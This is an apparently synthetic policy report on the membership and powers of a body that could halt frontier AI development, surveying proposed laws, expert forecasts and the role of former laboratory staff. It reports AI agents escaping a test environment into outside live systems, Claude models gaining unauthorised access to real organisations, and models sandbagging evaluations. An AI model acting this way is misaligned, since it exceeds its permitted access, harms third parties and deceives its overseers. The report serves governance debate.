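# Who should sit on a body with the power to halt frontier AI development, and how its members should be chosen

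## What a pause authority would decide, and who holds such power now

A pause authority is a body outside the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems, with the power to make them stop. Its members would vote on halt orders, which are binding and state what work must stop and for how long, and later on resumption decisions, which allow the work to start again. These decisions would cover the training and deployment of frontier systems, which are those at or near the highest capability yet reached. The organisations that train these systems are called frontier developers, and they include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google.

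No pause authority exists as of December 2026. In the preceding months, chief executives, their employees, scientists and legislators all called for some outside power to slow or block frontier development, but they said little or nothing about who would hold it.

The argument for putting the decision outside the companies starts with competition. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that each developer can slow only its own work, so a company that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Internal checks exist, but each binds only one company. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its board, can delay OpenAI's releases. The prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human input, adds to the worry because progress might then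 become too fast for anyone to check. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### To advise, to check and to stop

People who call for "oversight" of frontier AI may mean any of three powers, and each power may need a body with different members.

An adviser can only make recommendations, which others may ignore. In September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, named four experts to advise the state on independent oversight and on a "kill switch" for dangerous models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). Three of the four had held or advised on technology posts in the federal government. Their work contributed to a state report in November, which binds nobody until the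 legislature acts.

A checker has access to a developer's systems and records, tests them and reports the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Evaluators who disagree with a release can warn or publish, but they have no further power, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe of outside evaluators generally.

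Stopping a developer means giving it an order it must obey. The US government did this in June 2026, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access ended on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that officials restricted and released frontier models during those months with few rules and little transparency. A government can evidently stop a model without a pause authority. The reason to create one is to have known people give such orders, on stated grounds and through a procedure.

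A mandatory check may not include the power to stop a release. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in June, proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a framework of the same name that month. It found that CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one, and that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Under such a rule, the value of the check depends on how many testers the agency employs, and the seniority or independence of whoever signs the evaluation hardly matters.

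### The decisions in front of the members

A pause authority would first vote on whether the evidence justifies a halt. The OpenAI incident shows how thin that evidence may be when a decision is needed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A pause authority that met in May would have had only some odd network activity as evidence. Interpreting it takes technical judgement from both the members and the technical staff, who test systems and prepare the evidence but do not vote.

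Technical judgement will not settle the vote by itself, because the members can err in two directions. A missed halt lets dangerous work go on. A needless halt stops work that was safe enough. Suppose the members put the probability of serious harm, if work continues, at *p*. Call the cost of a missed halt *M* and the cost of a needless one *N*, and assume for simplicity that a halt would prevent the harm. Continuing then has an expected cost of *pM*, and halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*N*. Halting is the better choice when

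*p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*).

If a missed halt is 99 times as bad as a needless one, members should halt at any probability above 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Two members who both put the probability at 5% will therefore vote differently if one holds the first view and the other holds the second. People who understand the systems should estimate *p*, but the ratio of *M* to *N* is a judgement of acceptable risk, which a machine-learning researcher has no special claim to make on behalf of everyone else.

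People disagree about both numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests methods for keeping AI under control, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, attributes the recent incidents to engineering failures and not to any existential risk. Amodei himself counts the loss of AI's benefits, and the danger that authoritarian states build it first, among the drawbacks of stopping. A disaster may expose a mistaken decision not to halt, but nobody can observe whether a halted system would have been harmless, so critics can call almost any halt needless and the members can rarely prove otherwise.

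The second decision is which developers, and which of their activities, an order should cover. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. An order addressed to OpenAI alone would have left a similar weakness in place at Anthropic. The choice of activity matters as much. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing, while the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Members' independence also matters most in this decision, because an order that stops only one company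 gives its rivals time and customers. A member with a tie to any of these companies therefore has something to gain or lose from the order's scope.

A pause authority would also have to decide how long a halt lasts. The suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days. In a proposal of 30 November, Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Even these periods, which give a committee little time, are long for a company in a race. The members would have to choose whether a halt expires on a fixed date or runs until they lift it. If they are divided, a fixed date tends to let work restart when it should stay halted, while an open-ended halt may continue after it is no longer needed.

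Finally, the members would decide whether development can resume and what proof they should demand first. That proof usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much depends on who carries the burden of proof. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state's November plan would require companies to prove that they comply with state standards, and a court could make that proof a condition of further model development. The members need enough technical skill to find flaws in a well-made argument. They also need to withstand impatience from companies with large financial commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

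All four decisions may have to be made quickly, which makes careful proof difficult. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move beyond limits set in calmer times. A pause authority could similarly agree in advance on the findings that would trigger a short halt, and leave the harder questions for the days that follow. Its members would still have to decide whether the trigger had been a good one and whether to extend the halt.

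### What developers and scientists asked for

OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 comes closest to a request for a pause authority. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that would enable "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic had said days earlier that it would be wise to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, as Semafor also reported. But enabling coordination is weaker than ordering it, and the quoted passage leaves open who would sit in the organisation and how they would vote.

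By September, OpenAI had moved from proposing a body to proposing a standard. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asked governments to establish shared "safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop. Lehane called for democratically accountable standards and independent verification, but did not say who would judge whether a developer had met the standards.

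More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Any of the three powers would first require such tools, for example a reliable way to verify that a rival has slowed down. The signatories did not specify a body or its members. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, only the option of one.

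In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. The essay's one firm commitment was to outside evaluators, who would have the power to check. In the sequel of 30 November, he went further and now wants independent safety testing backed by government authority to block models found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Third parties would do the checking and the government would have the power to stop, but the proposal does not yet specify who would hold seats.

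In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) reports that they also demanded independent oversight of the models, but it mentions neither a power to halt a developer nor any rules for the body's membership.

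Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises that reporting without independent confirmation. The authority would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of the US brokerage industry. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The only known detail about membership is that the working group has discussed well-known figures for chief executive. Unlike FINRA, which works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the three companies' authority is intended to start without government oversight. The companies first wanted federal oversight but dropped the idea when a draft executive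 order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

### What law and agreement allow

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has the clearest standing power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act (2024) against providers of general-purpose models, the broad-use models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Articles 90 to 93 contain all three powers. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a risk. The Commission can evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wishes. It can then request that the provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission can remove a model from the European market but has no evident power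 to halt a training run in California or Beijing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, considers the Act sufficient against rogue AI systems. Her view is plausible for models already on sale in Europe, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

In the United States, state laws so far require disclosure and audits. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from November, lists California's requirement that large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and Illinois's requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. The federal proposals to suspend or shut down AI systems had not become law by then.

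At the federal level there is instead an agreement. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. It is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports. On 3 December the administration's AI task force (the Super Intelligence Force, which Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, place under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton) met the companies and set dates, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) carried:

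- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

All of this is checking done by people the companies hire or appoint. An auditor who finds a dangerous model can tell the board, but the agreed milestones do not require a halt.

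### The powers that legislators propose

California's plan of November 2026 describes in the most detail how a stop would work. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces state baseline standards, independent testing through training, development and deployment, and powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. A shutdown order would take effect at once, pending court review, and the developer could seek an injunction, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger has passed, so the plan partly settles how long a stop would last and when work could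 resume. After each order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and draw lessons. The shutdown power is narrow because it would apply only when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The cap would limit the pace of AI development rather than halt it in an emergency. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could limit the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin, who argues for the plan, notes that governor-elect Xavier Becerra left the cap out when he welcomed the other main proposals.

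Newsroom America reports in *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) that Becerra has promised to work on legislation from January. Newsom wants legislation sooner. His administration has drafted bills, and he has asked legislators to pass them within 30 days, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The calendar is an obstacle because, according to Wiblin, an ordinary law that California passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028 unless two thirds of both houses declare it urgent or the governor calls a special session.

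In Congress, the bill with the longest history is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessment. The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties in several of these areas. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November that keeps stronger state laws and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

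By 4 December the revised FRONTIER Act had two rivals, the SAFE AI Act (a bipartisan discussion draft in the House) and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require developers to keep capability growth within bounds. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on reporting by Politico.

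| Proposal | Who could order the stop | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| California plan | State officials, with court review afterwards | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control | UA.News |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The federal government, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department | A dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Hashim and colleagues |
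| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | A model seems unacceptably dangerous | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | The federal government, through licences | No release without prior approval | Hashim and colleagues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | After a covered incident | Broadband Breakfast |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | CNA |

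The grounds in the third column already partly determine the balance between needless halts and missed ones. Requiring imminent harm, as California's plan and Anthropic's draft do, makes needless halts less likely but missed ones more likely, since a training run may be dangerous long before anyone can show that harm is near. Licensing shifts the balance the other way, because the developer must wait for approval and an overworked regulator causes needless delay.

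No existing authority can halt all frontier developers, and none of these proposals would create one that could. The Commission's powers cover the European market. The US government has used export controls against particular American models. If its legislature acts and the courts agree, California could regulate companies that are based or do business in the state, but a Chinese developer with no business there would be unaffected. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, would create an international body for this purpose, but no state has signed it.

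The American proposals that identify who would order a pause name a cabinet secretary, a department, state officials or a judge, all of whom already hold office for other reasons. A judge is independent but knows little about AI. A cabinet secretary can act quickly but can be fired by a president who has dismissed calls for a slowdown. Nobody has yet had to specify which mix of people could together supply technical judgement, a defensible view of acceptable risk, independence and speed.

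## Seats for technical experts and former laboratory staff

Members of a pause authority will learn most of what they know about a frontier system from the company that built it. That company writes the safety case, runs many of the tests and knows which results it left out. The technical members' job is to find the weak points in the company's account and to vote on what they find. Former laboratory employees seem well suited to this because they have seen how companies prepare such accounts, although some still have ties to the companies.

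### What technical members must be able to do

Suppose a developer wants to let AI agents work unsupervised on its internal network, and its safety case rests on 1,000 trial runs in which no agent broke out of the test environment. A member who can read a safety case will first calculate how high the breakout rate could still be. If every run has the same independent chance of a breakout, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of runs). If the developer then starts 100,000 such runs a year, it could face up to about 300 breakouts.

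The member must also judge whether the trials measured what the developer claims. Some models can tell a test from real use and may perform below their ability in the test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) warns that a dangerous model could pass its tests this way. If the agents in the example could recognise the trial environment, the 0.3% limit would not apply to real use, however many runs the developer added.

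Missing evidence is the hardest fault to find because nothing in the document points to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders who rely on public information rarely learn the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. A good technical member therefore asks how many trials the developer ran and did not report, and whether the testers had the final version of the model. Brundage and colleagues also warn that even a sound audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes.

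### The kinds of expertise

No single profession teaches all the technical knowledge the body needs. Machine-learning researchers understand how training shapes a model and can judge whether a proposed fix is likely to work on a larger one. Evaluators design and run tests of what models can do, so they know how a test can go wrong. Someone who excels at making models more capable may never have tried to draw out an ability that a model conceals.

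A security specialist who investigates network intrusions is better placed than a machine-learning researcher to interpret the kind of odd traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May 2026. Assessing biological risk requires other specialists, because whether a model's answers would help someone produce a pathogen depends on practical laboratory steps that a computer scientist cannot assess.

Safety engineers from industries such as nuclear power and aviation are used to deciding from a written argument whether a plant or an aircraft may operate. They are also used to explicit limits. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which expects reactor designers to show that a large-scale core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. But safety engineers' methods depend on long operating records and well-understood ways of failing, and frontier AI has neither.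 Hastings-Woodhouse would also consider people who test and verify defence technology.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and they accept that one organisation may have to bring in others to cover all four. A pause authority can also divide the work. Every vote on a halt will depend on the quality of an evaluation and of a safety argument, so experts in each should hold voting seats. Biological expertise will matter in only some votes, and technical staff or outside consultants can supply it. The case for cybersecurity is harder to decide, but an expert in it should probably have a seat too, because the incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents breaking into other people's systems.

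### Why a publication record is weak proof

Publication records are a limited guide to filling technical seats, even though distinguished machine-learning researchers are the obvious candidates. A long list of papers is evidence that other researchers valued someone's methods and results, but it is much weaker evidence that the person can judge a rare disaster, because few of the papers will have been about one.

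Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

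People who did not know these ideas also tended to worry less. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

In this survey, familiarity only weakly predicts how people see the risk, though Hastings-Woodhouse cites the survey as evidence of a strong link. Field found a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The cause may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study, and they knew somewhat less than the other respondents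 about the harder machine-learning concepts. The survey supports the more modest conclusion that a good machine-learning researcher may never have engaged with the main arguments about catastrophic risk, so whoever makes the appointment has to check whether a candidate has done so.

The gap between professional groups matters more for a pause authority. Asked to rate the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.27, industry professionals 3.57, and safety researchers 1.57. Fewer than a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, so their average comes from a handful of people. If it is roughly right, though, a rule about which group counts as expert largely decides how a panel of experts will lean.

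### How experts disagree and how they err

Surveys have found a wide spread of opinion among AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 38% gave at least 10%. Seniority made little difference, so a rule that favours experienced researchers would not narrow the range of views.

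The next round of the survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power had risen to 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, and 26% of them put the chance at 25% or more. Only one in ten of the people invited replied, and researchers at frontier developers are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The estimates cover the whole future of AI, so they cannot stand in for *p*, the probability that one particular training run will do serious harm. But they do suggest that two well-qualified members could begin with very different views of the danger.

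The wording of a question can also greatly change experts' answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents in which year such machines would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable they would be by a given year. Respondents put the 50% point 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second. A pause authority's technical staff could unintentionally sway a vote by how they phrase the question. One precaution is to put it to the members in both forms.

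Researchers disagree about what AI systems can already do. Cybernews polled 103 published researchers online in early October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results in Romanian. About 26% thought AI systems could already speed up their own research and development, while 35% expected that to take another three to 25 years. The poll is small, but a pause authority might have to answer a similar question before any vote on recursive self-improvement.

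The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and the uncertainty each expert expresses accounts for the other half. A body with only one technical member would hear that person's uncertainty but miss the disagreement between experts.

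Experts also make the same errors as one another. In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. However, one reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% amounts to five correct solutions.

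A later round also suggests that experts underestimate progress. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, put an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Technical members who underestimate progress in this way would prepare for a dangerous system too late, which makes missed halts more likely. But these forecasts are about what AI can do, and someone who gets them wrong can still judge the danger correctly.

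### Choosing among experts who disagree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives little support for simply giving seats to the experts who forecast best. In that study 169 people, including experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. A good forecasting record is a reason to trust a candidate more about next year's capabilities, but not about the risk of catastrophe.

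The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which is a reason to seat several experts who disagree and to count all of their estimates. This helps only partly, because a median cannot remove an error that nearly everyone makes. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the experts had given it an 8.6% chance of doing so by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Even the combined forecasts did not clearly beat a simple extension of the existing trend. The technical staff should therefore put a plain trend line next to the members' estimates.

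A pause authority could use the Delphi method to record what each member thinks before the most senior or most confident one speaks. In this method, experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasoning and then revise. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which MIT researchers took 272 experts from 37 countries through three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. They still did not agree on priorities. Only 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, though no other risk came up more often. In an emergency, the authority may have time for only one round.

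The people who choose the members should test candidates for skill, not for their opinions about the risk. They could give every candidate the same flawed safety case and see which flaws each one finds. They could also ask what evidence would lead the candidate to vote for a halt and what would lead them to vote against one, since a candidate who cannot answer both questions has already decided.

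### Former laboratory staff

Former employees know how test results become a published report, who selects them, which records exist and how a team behaves when a release date is close. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), resigned in September 2026 and wrote about what he had seen. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his claim that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race". If he is right, outsiders could not have learned this from published safety documents.

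But Coxon also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. If he sat on a pause authority, either company could say that he had made up his mind before seeing the evidence. His view may be a fair conclusion from three years inside, or a grievance may have influenced it, and his fellow members would have no good way to tell. The authority can instead call him as a witness and use his knowledge without giving him a vote.

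Other former employees cannot speak so freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public. Ordinary confidentiality terms are harder to drop because they also protect legitimate trade secrets. A member who knows about a concealed test result but is barred from mentioning it could be less useful than an outsider who is free to ask. The law that creates a pause authority should therefore release members from such terms in the authority's proceedings. Many former employees also still hold shares, which need separate rules.

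Several former employees already work in oversight, though none of them can halt a developer. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning language models with what people intend, and left in 2021. In 2024 the US Commerce Department put him in charge of safety at its AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI. He gave up his seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board, to take the post. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, founded METR. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on policy before founding AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI developers.

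Loyalty does not seem to have silenced former laboratory staff. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on METR's own account, that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. METR, whose founder is a former OpenAI employee, had therefore publicly described how little OpenAI let it see. Brundage and his co-authors call for cooling-off periods between industry and audit work in both directions, which would restrict people with careers like his. These few cases do not rule out less visible favours. METR also depends on developers for continued access, which could make it cautious whoever had founded it.

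Christiano's case is a better test of prejudgement. In September 2026 he said he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A developer might call that bias, but any expert who has thought hard about the subject will have a view, including those who think the danger is exaggerated. A rule against public statements would mostly favour people who keep their views to themselves.

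The objection that inside knowledge goes stale is stronger. When Christiano took his government post, he had been out of OpenAI for about three years, during which it released ChatGPT and GPT-4. He could still judge an evaluation, but he no longer knew from his own work how OpenAI ran its systems. METR's investigators had to go into OpenAI's offices to learn what its agents had done, even though METR's founder had once worked there. Current access can also make up for never having been an employee. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

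Former employees know most on the day they leave, when their ties and resentments are also strongest. A cooling-off period weakens those ties and resentments, but it also makes their knowledge less current. They still keep a sense of how companies select results and where they might hide bad ones, which justifies a voting seat for someone who left years ago and has shown sound judgement since. People who left recently are more useful as witnesses, or on the technical staff if they have no remaining ties to the company under review.

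### Advising without a vote: the Interim Committee of 1945

A pause authority could draw on technical knowledge without giving experts seats. The US government did roughly this in 1945, when it set up the Interim Committee to advise the President on nuclear energy and on the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. Four Manhattan Project physicists formed a scientific panel. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. The government had created the panel partly to appease scientists who worried about using the bomb first and about an arms race with the Soviet Union.

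The committee's full members included scientists, such as the engineer Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant, who ran much of the country's wartime research. But they voted only on what to recommend, and President Truman made the decision.

The case only partly supports the usual lesson that experts need a vote, because the four physicists on the panel agreed with the committee. In June 1945 they reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use of the bomb. The scientists who objected were outside the panel and had to make their case in the Franck Report and in a petition that Leo Szilard organised. Giving the panel votes would therefore have changed nothing, though appointing different physicists might have changed its advice. The panel's physicists also told the committee that they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that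 atomic power would bring.

Whether experts have a vote matters most when they disagree with everyone else. The chair of a pause authority can summarise an adviser's warning in one sentence or leave it until after the decision. The chair could not do that to a technical member, who can vote against letting development resume and put the reasons on record. Advisers have the advantage of being able to say what they think without bargaining for a majority. The technical staff are advisers in this sense, so they should be able to write to all the members without going through the chair.

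### The 2025 proposal for a board of experts

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks, and runs it as a single project. A civilian board of technical experts would oversee the project. An act of Congress would let the board approve or refuse the training of a large model at each new level of computing power, and the use of finished models inside the project for specified research. The project's engineers would give the board a safety case at each checkpoint, and the board would make the final decision on whether training resumes after a pause.

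Hastings-Woodhouse's design combines the expertise of one American nuclear body with the power of another. The law requires members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to be respected experts in nuclear safety, but the Department of Energy can reject the board's recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules, but the act that established it does not require its five members to have any particular qualification.

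The argument for including experts is that someone has to judge whether a safety case holds up, and a board that cannot follow the case has to trust whoever explains it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so pauses will probably be necessary. The board may have to refuse the same project several times despite its developers' impatience, and members need enough confidence in their own judgement to do so. Candidates should therefore show that they understand loss of control and serious misuse in particular. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for them at CAISI and at independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, although it is unclear how many such people are available.

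The case for members who understand the evidence is just as strong for a pause authority, but their independence matters more because a single government project has no domestic rivals that could gain from a halt.

The main objection is that the board would also set the acceptable level of risk. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and would have a separate team estimate the risks, because what to do about a risk involves value judgements, but the proposal still leaves the thresholds to the board. In terms of the halting rule, its experts would choose the ratio of *M* to *N* as well as estimate *p*. Their choice could differ from the public's, because people who expect more from a technology may well accept more risk to get it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of spring 2026, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect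 on the United States over the next 20 years, against 42% of the public.

Someone else could set the risk threshold in advance, so that the technical members decide only whether the safety case meets it. Nuclear regulation works roughly like this once there is a limit on the chance of a meltdown. It would work less well for AI because nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe nearly as precisely. The members will often have to decide whether weak evidence is good enough, which is partly a judgement about how much risk other people should bear. Technical members should have a full vote on such questions, but members from other backgrounds should vote too.

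## Seats for officials, ethicists and the public

The case for giving votes to people who could not review a safety case themselves starts from the premises that a decision to halt depends on how much risk is acceptable as well as how likely harm is, and that technical expertise gives nobody special authority over acceptable risk. A security researcher may be the right person to estimate how often an AI agent will break out of its test environment, but that expertise does not entitle them to decide whether a company may expose other people's hospitals and power grids to that risk.

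Together these premises show that experts should not settle the matter alone, but they leave open who should join them. The argument needs a third premise to settle that, which is that people who will bear a risk, or lose the benefits of a halted technology, should have a say in whether to take it. This is a good reason to seat representatives of the public, elected or otherwise, but a weaker reason to seat an ethicist, who bears no more of the risk than anyone else and so has to be chosen for skill.

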